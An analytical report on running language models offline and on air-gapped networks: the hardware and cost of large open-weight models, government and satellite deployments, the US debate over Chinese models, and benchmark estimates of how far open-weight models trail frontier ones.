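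Version 0.14.1 fixed that flaw. GitLab's example commands install version 0.18.1, which includes that fix but not the later fix to the check on model files, released in 0.22.0. An administrator who copied the commands exactly would install a version with a known flaw, although it matters only on servers that use Python's optimised mode.

Updates can also break things. Each GitLab release requires particular versions of the gateway and the agent's workspace, so staff have to find out which ones and bring them in together. The weights don't need to change, so an installation can run this month's software with a model from last year.

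Teams often forget to plan for testing, according to the engineer's blog tianpan.co (2026). Many quality tests download their questions from the internet and use a hosted model to mark the answers. Inside the air gap, staff have to bring in the questions themselves and have people or another local model mark the answers. A weak marker will miss mistakes, and someone who tampered with a model could also have tampered with the test. Speed is easier to measure. Red Hat (2025) describes running a tool called GuideLLM entirely inside a disconnected system. It measures how well a server handles many requests, including how long users will wait, but doesn't check whether the answers are right.

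### Hardware for the largest models

Mistral Small fits on one workstation card, but the largest open-weight models need a server with eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights, which would take up 1.39 TB at four bits each, but AMD (2026) gives the actual size as 1.56 TB. The experts take up 1.45 TB, at 4.25 bits per weight including their scaling factors. The other 2% of the weights add 0.11 TB because Moonshot left them at 16 bits.

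Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. At 4.5 bits each, they would need about 0.62 TB.

| Server with eight GPUs | Total memory | Can it hold Kimi K3? | Can it hold Ergo at 4.5 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.13 TB | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.44 TB | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 TB | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI355X | 2.3 TB | Yes | Yes |

AMD tested Kimi K3 on eight MI355X processors. AMD's software cuts each expert's weights into eight slices and puts one on each processor. For every token, the processors calculate with their own slices and combine the results over fast connections. Each processor also needs its own copy of some smaller tables, so it holds 205 GB instead of the 195 GB an even split would give. A conversation of a million tokens would add about 15 GB per processor. Together, the model and the conversation take up 71% of each processor's memory, not counting the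 memory the software itself needs.

AMD's figures also give a rough limit on speed. For each token, a processor has to read about 3 GB of expert weights and 24 GB of weights that every token uses. At 8 TB per second, a single user can get at most about 290 tokens per second.

An office installation has to respond quickly to several users at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives eight GB300 or MI355X processors as the minimum and recommends several servers for production traffic. In one of its set-ups, one server processes prompts and a second generates the answers, because the two jobs place different demands on the hardware. The first server also reserves 2.4 TB of ordinary memory for key-value caches, in case users return to earlier conversations.

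Servers of this class cost very roughly half a million dollars each in 2025, and an organisation that can't tolerate an outage needs at least two. Spread over five years, a pair costs about $200,000 a year. That is $200 a year per person for an office of 1,000, if two servers can handle their requests, and $10,000 a year per person for a law firm of 20. Electricity adds only around $12,000 a year for a server drawing 14 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but specialist staff would add much more.

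A firm of 20 is therefore more likely to use a model of around 30 billion weights on a single workstation. It may also be able to buy a ready-made system. *Open-weight models power private AI on NetApp and Iterate.ai* (Stevens, 2026) describes one that combines storage hardware with software for running models on a company's own data.

### Installations on isolated networks

In June 2026 Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, announced that it would bring Nvidia's Nemotron open-weight models to air-gapped systems for US agencies. According to Nvidia, agencies will be able to train the models further on their data, own the resulting weights and keep improving them without sending anything outside their systems. A hosted provider would rarely give customers the weights. Nvidia has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the processors as well as publishing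 the models, and in its announcement it names no agency and gives no results.

In *AI in the Dark*, a talk at the Devoxx Belgium conference in October, Gheorghe-Roman (2026) described how Systematic, a Danish defence software company, took an AI service from a demonstration to daily use on an air-gapped defence network. The difficulties included slow local models, tools that had to work without outside services, and invented answers. A developer who uses hosted models can respond to invented answers by switching to another provider's model in minutes, but on an isolated network the replacement first has to go through the whole transfer and testing process. Gheorghe-Roman also stressed the need for human oversight.

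China's armed forces have also sought models for offline use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American investigators found procurement records for a military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A separate tender, for a military cyber training centre, required DeepSeek. The records don't show whether the military has installed any of these models.

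Closed models can also run in isolation. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Since 2025 Google has sold Gemini on servers that customers can keep in their own buildings and run with no outside connection. To protect its weights, Google relies on processors that encrypt the contents of their memory and release the key only to approved software. The customer has the machine but can't copy or alter the weights.

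Google can't see what people type into Gemini on an isolated network, so the main difference from an open-weight model is what the customer may do with the model. A ministry that buys Gemini gets a stronger model than it could download and a supplier responsible for updates, but it depends on Google for the next version and the contract. It can train Nemotron or Kimi K3, move either model to other hardware and keep it indefinitely.

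### The dispute over Chinese models

In a report published on 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

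The companies in the report adopted the models for practical reasons. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where each day they help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The chief executive of DevRev, a customer-support software company that is not in the report, told Gillin that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier models on business tasks, citing a benchmark that DevRev created.

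The chairs compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs argue that models are even harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

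The report's own evidence supports the point about tracing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the difficulty of switching, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on phone masts. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

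The risk of sending data to China is also smaller than the comparison suggests. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces it. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which changing servers would not fix.

The chairs expect dependence to grow as Chinese developers tighten their licences and Beijing considers restricting foreign access to the best models. Companies would then fall behind if no other supplier offered anything as good for the price, and the chairs concede that American developers don't yet do so. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme first among their recommendations.

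Another of the report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. None of the 12 is law. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always put lower costs ahead of security. The chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The eight-country guidance recommends the same kind of list for every AI system, whatever country its model comes from. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have learned from Anysphere about Moonshot's model.

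## How many systems run without any connection

Companies struggle to trace the models inside their own products. Models that run offline are even harder to count, because a disconnected machine sends out nothing to count. Up to a billion phones can probably run a language model without a connection, but nearly all of them are online most of the time. Far fewer systems stay offline, have little contact with people and control nothing. None of the documented cases below, most of them in space, meets all three conditions.

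### What the counts measure

Phones make up the largest group. Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI smartphone cumulative shipments surpass 500 million* reports that more than 500 million phones capable of running generative AI had shipped by the third quarter of 2025, and projects a billion a year later. Counterpoint's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) supports the projection. It forecasts total shipments of 1.08 billion phones in 2026, and if 45% of them are capable, cumulative shipments of capable phones would have been just under a billion by the end of September.

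Shipments include phones that people have since broken or thrown away, and many owners of a capable phone never use the model. Counterpoint's analysts say "a clear gap remains" between owners and users. The company also counts 250 million older phones that gained some AI features through updates. The best known of these features, Circle to Search, searches online, so having it doesn't show that a phone has a model on it.

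Google (2026) reported in April that its closed model Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices. This narrower figure excludes iPhones and any Android phone that relies on another company's model.

Download figures are larger but harder to interpret. Google reports more than 400 million downloads of its open-weight Gemma models since the first generation. Download counters record requests for files, not the number of people or running copies. Someone who compares five compressed versions of a model adds five downloads and may keep none of them. A rented server that fetches the weights whenever it starts can add hundreds of downloads a month. Downloads can also undercount use, since staff at an air-gapped site may download a model once and install it on fifty machines. Overcounting is probably the bigger problem, because automated systems repeat downloads far more often than people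 share copies.

The makers of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio could estimate their users by counting update requests, but this count would miss every machine that never connects. Ollama's count would also include people who use only its hosted models. Internet scans also miss every offline machine, but they give a minimum for one kind of installation, such as the about 23,000 Ollama servers that SentinelLABS saw repeatedly.

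Surveys have a different weakness, because they can count developers who use open models without running them offline. Mozilla and SlashData found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both. The 79% includes developers who rent an open model from a hosting company. The figures also leave no room for developers who use neither kind, so the survey seems to have excluded them. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which suggests that much of the 79% is experimentation. A better survey would ask organisations where their servers are and what they connect to, although organisations with air-gapped networks have the most reason not to answer.

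Brief disconnection, at least, is common. Roughly a million people are on commercial flights at any moment. If a third of them carry a capable phone and leave it in flight mode, more than 300,000 phones in the air could run a model offline. Most will reconnect within hours.

### Three conditions for isolation

A system meets a stricter test if it has no internet connection, people don't regularly give it instructions or read its output, and it can't obtain or direct resources such as money, computing power or equipment.

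| Category | Is it offline? | Do people leave it alone? | Is it unable to control resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistants | Only at times | No | Depends on the apps it can use |
| Home machines | Some are | Rarely | Not if it runs a coding agent |
| Private servers | Rarely | No | Depends on the software around it |
| Air-gapped networks | Yes, from outside networks | No | Depends on the software around it |
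| Remote equipment | Often | Not in the cases below | Usually |

Nearly all installed models have contact with humans, because people generally install a model in order to use it. Staff on an air-gapped defence network, for example, put questions to the model all day. If the model can only answer them, it controls nothing, but an agent that can start programs on the network's servers controls computing power even without the internet.

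Phone assistants are becoming more connected to other apps and online services. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026) describes an experimental Android feature that lets apps offer their functions to AI agents. Another tool lets developers keep an app's prompts on the phone with an "only on device" setting, or choose to prefer a hosted model. According to The Decoder, an app that demonstrates Gemma 4 on phones runs the model locally, but its built-in tools need the internet.

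Home computers can run language models without anyone typing a prompt. For example, the TerminalBytes blogger's computer summarises news feeds every morning, though it needs the internet to fetch them, and he reads the result.

### Models in orbit and in the field

Satellites and space stations are better candidates. A satellite in low orbit is within range of a given ground station for only minutes at a time, and it often records more data than it can send down.

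| System | Model | Task | Who reads the output | How operators update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Llama, International Space Station | Llama 3.2, probably 11B | Answers questions about repairs | Astronauts | Unclear |
| Wukong AI, Tiangong space station | Chinese open model, size unclear | Answers questions about the station | The crew | Unclear |
| YAM-9 satellite | Gemma 3, at least 4B | Classifies and describes images | Operators on the ground | They send new prompts |
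| Satellite running Satlyt's software | Gemma 3 1B | Diagnoses software faults | Operators on the ground | Unclear |
| Vigoride 7 satellite | Liquid AI model, size unclear | Described an image of Earth | The company's staff | The onboard server is programmable |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation | Ten models, two of them 8B | Analyses images and astronomical data | Researchers on the ground | They can send new models |
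| Suncatcher satellite | Gemma 4, size unclear | Answers test prompts | Google's engineers | They send new prompts |
| Offline cassava app | Image classifier, not a language model | Identifies plant diseases | Farmers and agricultural advisers | Through the app store |

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the consultancy Booz Allen put a text-only language model on the International Space Station in August 2024, and HPE believes it was the first in space. Space Llama, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that can also read images, followed in April 2025. Meta released image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 with 11 and 90 billion weights, and only the smaller is likely to fit on the small, rugged computers that Booz Allen describes.

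Astronauts can ask Space Llama about a repair instead of searching through binders or waiting for instructions from Earth. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April found the system "fully functional". Space Llama reached level 8 on a technology readiness scale, where level 9 means a technology has worked successfully on missions. No known method can guarantee that a language model will never hallucinate, although Booz Allen says its safeguards do.

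A cargo craft delivered Wukong AI to China's Tiangong station in July 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that the crew used it to help with a spacewalk soon afterwards. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* describes it as a question-and-answer system with its own computing hardware. The models on both stations still have human contact, since their users live a few metres from the computer.

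The American company Loft Orbital launched YAM-9, an uncrewed satellite, in autumn 2025. In April 2026, engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran Gemma 3 on the satellite to analyse images of Earth. According to TechCrunch's *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (2026), they could ask for places where the natural landscape meets human development, or for infrastructure around railway hubs. The smallest Gemma 3 model that can read images has 4 billion weights.

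*NAVI-Orbital* (2026), the engineers' paper, reports that the system correctly classified 88% of 7,960 images in tests on the ground. By July it had processed only two live captures in orbit, according to ScienceAlert's *This AI satellite can identify what it sees from space*, and the team hadn't tested how it responds to prompts designed to mislead it.

Operators give YAM-9 a new task by sending it a new prompt. Earlier satellites needed new software, which engineers had to retest first. Sending a prompt is also much faster than replacing the weights. A 4B model at 4.5 bits per weight takes up 2.25 GB, which would take five hours to send at one megabit per second, or about 30 ten-minute passes. A 1,000-character prompt would take less than a hundredth of a second. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) applies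 the same approach to satellites that inspect other spacecraft.

Satlyt, which makes software for spacecraft, runs a smaller model for a narrower job. When an image-processing program fails, the model reads the error messages and writes a short diagnosis. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* gives an example in which the model reduced 1,319 bytes of messages to a 469-byte diagnosis. An ordinary compression program could save much of that space too, so the diagnosis itself is probably more useful than the saving. This system may be the closest to meeting all three conditions, because it can start from an error message instead of a person's question and has no authority to act. But operators on the ground read its diagnoses and decide what to do.

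China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) reports that GuoXing Aerospace transmitted Alibaba's Qwen3 to its satellites and ran it entirely in orbit. These appear to be the satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, and China launched 12 of them in May 2025. The Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reports that they carry ten AI models. Of the two with 8 billion parameters, one analyses images of Earth and the other tracks changes in the night sky, so the latter may not be a language model.

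In March 2026 that constellation also sent tasks to two robots on Earth, according to China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit*. The robots had stronger antennas to receive the satellites' signals. A system that can direct equipment this way fails the test even if it never connects to the internet.

Google's Suncatcher satellite has the most powerful hardware of the group. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes its answer as the first from orbit by a data-centre-class TPU, Google's own AI chip. Engineers sent a prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, and a haiku came back as it flew over Svalbard. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite carries four TPUs but has only enough power to run one at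 a time, for about 20 minutes. Google is now testing how the chips cope with heat and radiation, which can change bits in memory without warning and so could slightly alter a model that nobody has updated.

The tool in Mozilla's example of East African farmers diagnosing cassava leaves offline isn't isolated in this sense. Mozilla doesn't name it, but PlantVillage Nuru, a free Android app built at Penn State, fits the description. According to CGIAR, an agricultural research organisation, Nuru uses a convolutional neural network, which recognises patterns in images and doesn't write text. If Nuru is the tool Mozilla means, the tool isn't a language model, and the person holding the phone reads every result.

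### Why none of them passes

No documented case therefore meets all three conditions. The known or likely sizes of the language models that come closest range from 1 billion to about 11 billion weights. These models can describe a photograph, explain an error message or find an answer in a manual.

The result has a practical reason, which is that a model is useless to its owner if nobody reads its output and it can't act on anything. The main exception would be a recorder that people rarely visit, such as a wildlife camera that writes descriptions for a researcher to collect once a year. A system could also become isolated by accident, for example if a satellite's radio failed while its computer kept working, but then nobody could confirm that the model was still running.

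The search behind this count covered spacecraft, space stations and the cassava tool. It did not cover drones, ground vehicles, submarines or unattended sensors, so there may be documented cases among those. The list is probably incomplete even for space. Kepler Communications, which operates the largest group of graphics processors in orbit, told TechCrunch that there had been "several undisclosed use cases" of its computers. The company declined to say whether these included models that interpret images.

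Competing claims to be first also suggest that nobody has a full list of these systems. GGBA, a Swiss investment agency, described the image caption from Vigoride 7 in April 2026 as the first public demonstration of a large language model running in orbit, but HPE had announced one on the space station 20 months earlier. *NAVI-Orbital* makes a similar claim for models that read images, although HPE says Space Llama, which it dates to 2025, was also such a model.

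### Announced plans

Several projects would put more models in space, but they aren't deployed yet, so they don't belong in this count. Satlyt has prepared software for up to 50 spacecraft in 2026, and the newer Gemma 4 model it hopes to use is still in ground tests. Google plans two more satellites for 2027, if its chips prove durable enough. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a plan for 50 satellites whose customers could choose among open models on board. HPE has delivered a computer for a Moon rover due to launch in late 2026.

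Other work is still at the laboratory stage. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language* (2026) reports that Gemma 3n processed satellite images in under two seconds on about 15 watts, which a small spacecraft could supply. Google Cloud and NASA have built a trial version of a medical assistant for crews who can't reach a doctor on Earth.

Some of these plans would reduce human contact by giving the model more to do. Loft wants 50 to 100 satellites like YAM-9 to watch a coastline or border continuously and report only when they find something. Boeing has built a prototype language model on space-grade hardware and describes letting onboard AI carry out "limited, tested actions" while a spacecraft is out of contact. Such a system would control part of the spacecraft with less frequent human checks.

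## How far offline models trail frontier systems

An offline user's lag behind the frontier depends on both what developers publish and what the user's hardware can hold. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a broad index of benchmarks. The best models for a single graphics card were probably six to ten months behind, and those for phones well over a year. The real gaps are likely larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen.

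### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first date on which a closed model reached it, and counts the days in between. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they took different tests.

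Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The 93 days are the time since a model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. That figure isn't a forecast of when an open-weight model will reach 368, and nobody can measure that lag until one does.

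The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By the same method, Raschka found release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These release-day figures understate how far behind users are for most of the time between releases.

### Why other estimates are longer

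The research group Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by averaging the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

"Clearly better" has a statistical meaning here. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so Kimi could count as having caught up despite its lower score. When Epoch instead required the open-weight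 model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Raschka's rule is close to Epoch's stricter one, so it doesn't explain why he finds a shorter lag. The two estimates also differ in their dates and tests, and the choice of tests can greatly affect the estimated lag.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to pass each score that a closed model had passed. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which withhold their questions or answers. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, whether or not they mean to.

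Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar difference when it rebuilt its other measure, the Intelligence Index, in October. Private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the new version. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights, so the best model people could download that day trailed by more than 12 points.

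Secrecy may not explain the whole increase. The company also replaced several tests or made them harder, so scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable. Testers who want to protect private questions often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another hosting company, whose copy of the model may perform slightly worse. But Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers tune them more heavily for public ones.

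### The lag in particular skills

An average over many benchmarks can hide a longer lag in one skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two such results from autumn 2026. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

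The UK's AI Security Institute had tested models' cyber skills that summer. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, depending on the kind of task. On 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a particular flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

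The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen. The institute warned that the lag it had found, four to seven months, did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Epoch later found a longer lag, which is consistent with that warning, although the two groups used different tests.

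A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much weaker if the frontier advanced a lot in those months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

### What each kind of hardware can run

The 93-day figure applies only to people with servers, because the top three open-weight models that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in April each had at least a trillion weights. A separate comparison is needed for smaller models.

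The scores for the single-card tier come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a German-language list from December. Its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* covers models small enough for most recent phones. The server figures are Raschka's. Lags marked "probably" are estimates explained below.

| Hardware | Open-weight model | Progress Index score | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
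|---|---|---|---|
| Server with several data-centre GPUs | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| Server with several data-centre GPUs | Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days |
| Single graphics card | Qwen 4 35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini | 300 | Probably 6 to 10 months |
| Single graphics card | Gemma 4 31B | 253 | Probably 16 months or more |
| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 242 | Probably 16 months or more |

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released that July, scored 53 on the then-current Intelligence Index, a level that OpenAI's o3-mini had passed six months before. Epoch cautioned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

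The single-card lag seems to have changed little since then. Raschka's figures imply that it was at least 177 days in December 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored at least 323 on 9 June, so a closed model had reached 300 by that date. The upper estimate depends on how Qwen3.8-27B compares with Claude Opus 4.6.

Gemma 4 31B scored about the same as GPT-5 set to low reasoning in an April 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so Gemma 4 was at least eight months behind the frontier when Google released it in April and at least 16 months behind by December.

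No one seems to have published a lag for phone-sized models. K2 Horizon 3.7B has the highest score among them, 242, followed by MiniCPM5-2B with 221. K2 Horizon scores lower than Gemma 4 31B, so its lag should be at least as long as Gemma's 16 months. That estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes. Apple's on-device models aren't on the list because their weights are closed.

An expensive phone could hold K2 Horizon 7B, which scores 256, slightly more than Gemma 4 31B, a model with more than four times as many weights. But high scores usually depend on long reasoning. If K2 Horizon 7B needed as many tokens per task as Qwen3.8-27B, about 110,000, a phone generating 14 tokens per second would need more than two hours and most of its battery to finish one task.

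The same problem is milder on home computers. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave Qwen3.8-27B a score of 303 in November with its longest reasoning, 283 with short reasoning and 262 with none. Turning reasoning off lowers the score by 41 points, more than the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier. A user who cuts reasoning to get faster answers may be much further behind than the headline score suggests, and compressing the model to fit on a graphics card lowers performance slightly more.

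### Does Qwen3.8-27B match Claude Opus 4.6?

About a day after Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, Pesce wrote in *AI Comes Home* that it was roughly equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. He based this on its benchmark results and most of a day spent using it. If he was right, a home computer in August could run a model only six months behind the frontier.

Scores on the Intelligence Index at that time support him. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the model was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used June data from the same index and found that GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51. Opus 4.6 came out a month before GPT-5.4, so it must have scored below 51.

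The June and August scores aren't quite comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and 53 in August, which suggests changes to the index added about two points. Qwen3.8-27B's August score of 52 would then equal about 50 in June, roughly level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it.

On the newer, mostly private version of the index, Qwen's 27B model scores only 20, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Harder tests lower every model's score, but Qwen's model also fell relative to other models, from one point behind GLM-5.2, then among the best open-weight models, to less than half the current leader's score. Pesce's claim holds on the August index, but that index probably overstated the small model's ability on unfamiliar problems.

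The upper end of the single-card estimate also comes from the match with Opus 4.6, which was ten months old by 3 December. Qwen 4 35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini had come out in the meantime, but they score about the same as Qwen3.8-27B, so the best single-card models improved little that autumn while frontier models kept improving.

### Long tasks and everyday work

Most benchmark questions are shorter and tidier than the work people want done. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. At the closed models' rate of progress, the best of them could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models could.

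The difference looks larger on Epoch's index, where open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in task length, so 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long. That relationship may have changed since, so the true ratio could lie between the two figures.

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the task. Open-weight models can struggle with very long texts. In a test that hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. On a set of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. On command-line tasks, Kimi K3 was almost level with the best closed model.

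In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four benchmarks of long tasks into one measure, but they acknowledge that its scores can mislead. Kimi K3 may score higher on it than Fable 5, yet people at their analyst firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefer Fable for daily work. They give two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and developers can raise public scores by training on imitations of the tests.

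### Knowing a fact and looking it up

Hosted models usually come with web search, which offline models lack. This matters most for factual questions. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions it published in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly without search and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%. Versions of both models that could search the web, released in March 2025, scored 90% and 88%.

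Web access may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI had trained the new versions to use search and newer models also store more knowledge. Still, the comparison explains why going offline hurts small models most. The small model was almost as good as the large one when it only had to find the answer and read it, but without search it had to rely on its weights, which held far less knowledge than the large model's.

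A small offline model can hold fewer facts than a hosted one, and it can't look up the ones it lacks. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know is especially valuable offline, since the user may have no quick way to check. In the current Intelligence Index, correct answers on a knowledge test count for 10% of the score, and avoiding invented answers counts for 5%.

Other scores partly depend on internet access. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), an earlier version of the index included GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks in which models could browse the web. Qwen3.8-27B's August score of 52 is therefore not a purely offline result.

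An offline model can still run code, use a calculator and search files on the same machine if the software is installed. Its owner can also download reference works in advance. The text of English Wikipedia fits in a few tens of gigabytes, and the search systems that organisations use for their own documents would work on it too. The model could then look up many settled facts, such as the boiling point of a solvent, but not yesterday's news or the documentation for a program released last week.

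### Is the gap closing?

The answer depends on the test, and on where the comparison starts.

| Source | Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Benchmarks chosen for each period | 8.5 months, from September 2024 | 4.8 to 6 months, from late 2025 |
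| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | 3 months, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |

The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both public and private tests. This is almost the opposite of the trend in yaroslavvb's data, where the gap was widest in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and then shrank.

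Cloutier and colleagues argue against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each test is useful only for a while. They divide the history into three periods: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. In each period, a closed laboratory made an advance and open-weight developers later worked out how to copy it. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period.

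The latest halving in catch-up time is measured from Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Three periods are also too few to establish a rule.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed the danger of extending such trends. In June he fitted a straight line to the lags on the Intelligence Index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe this projection, because when he did the same for 18 individual benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

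This evidence fits a roughly constant lag of several months better than a steadily shrinking or growing one. The lag fluctuates as each side releases new models, and it is longer on unfamiliar problems.

### What could change it

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps open-weight developers catch up with closed models. It shortens the lag but can't eliminate it, because outsiders can't collect a model's answers before its release. Closed providers can also make distillation harder, as Anthropic does by blocking attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

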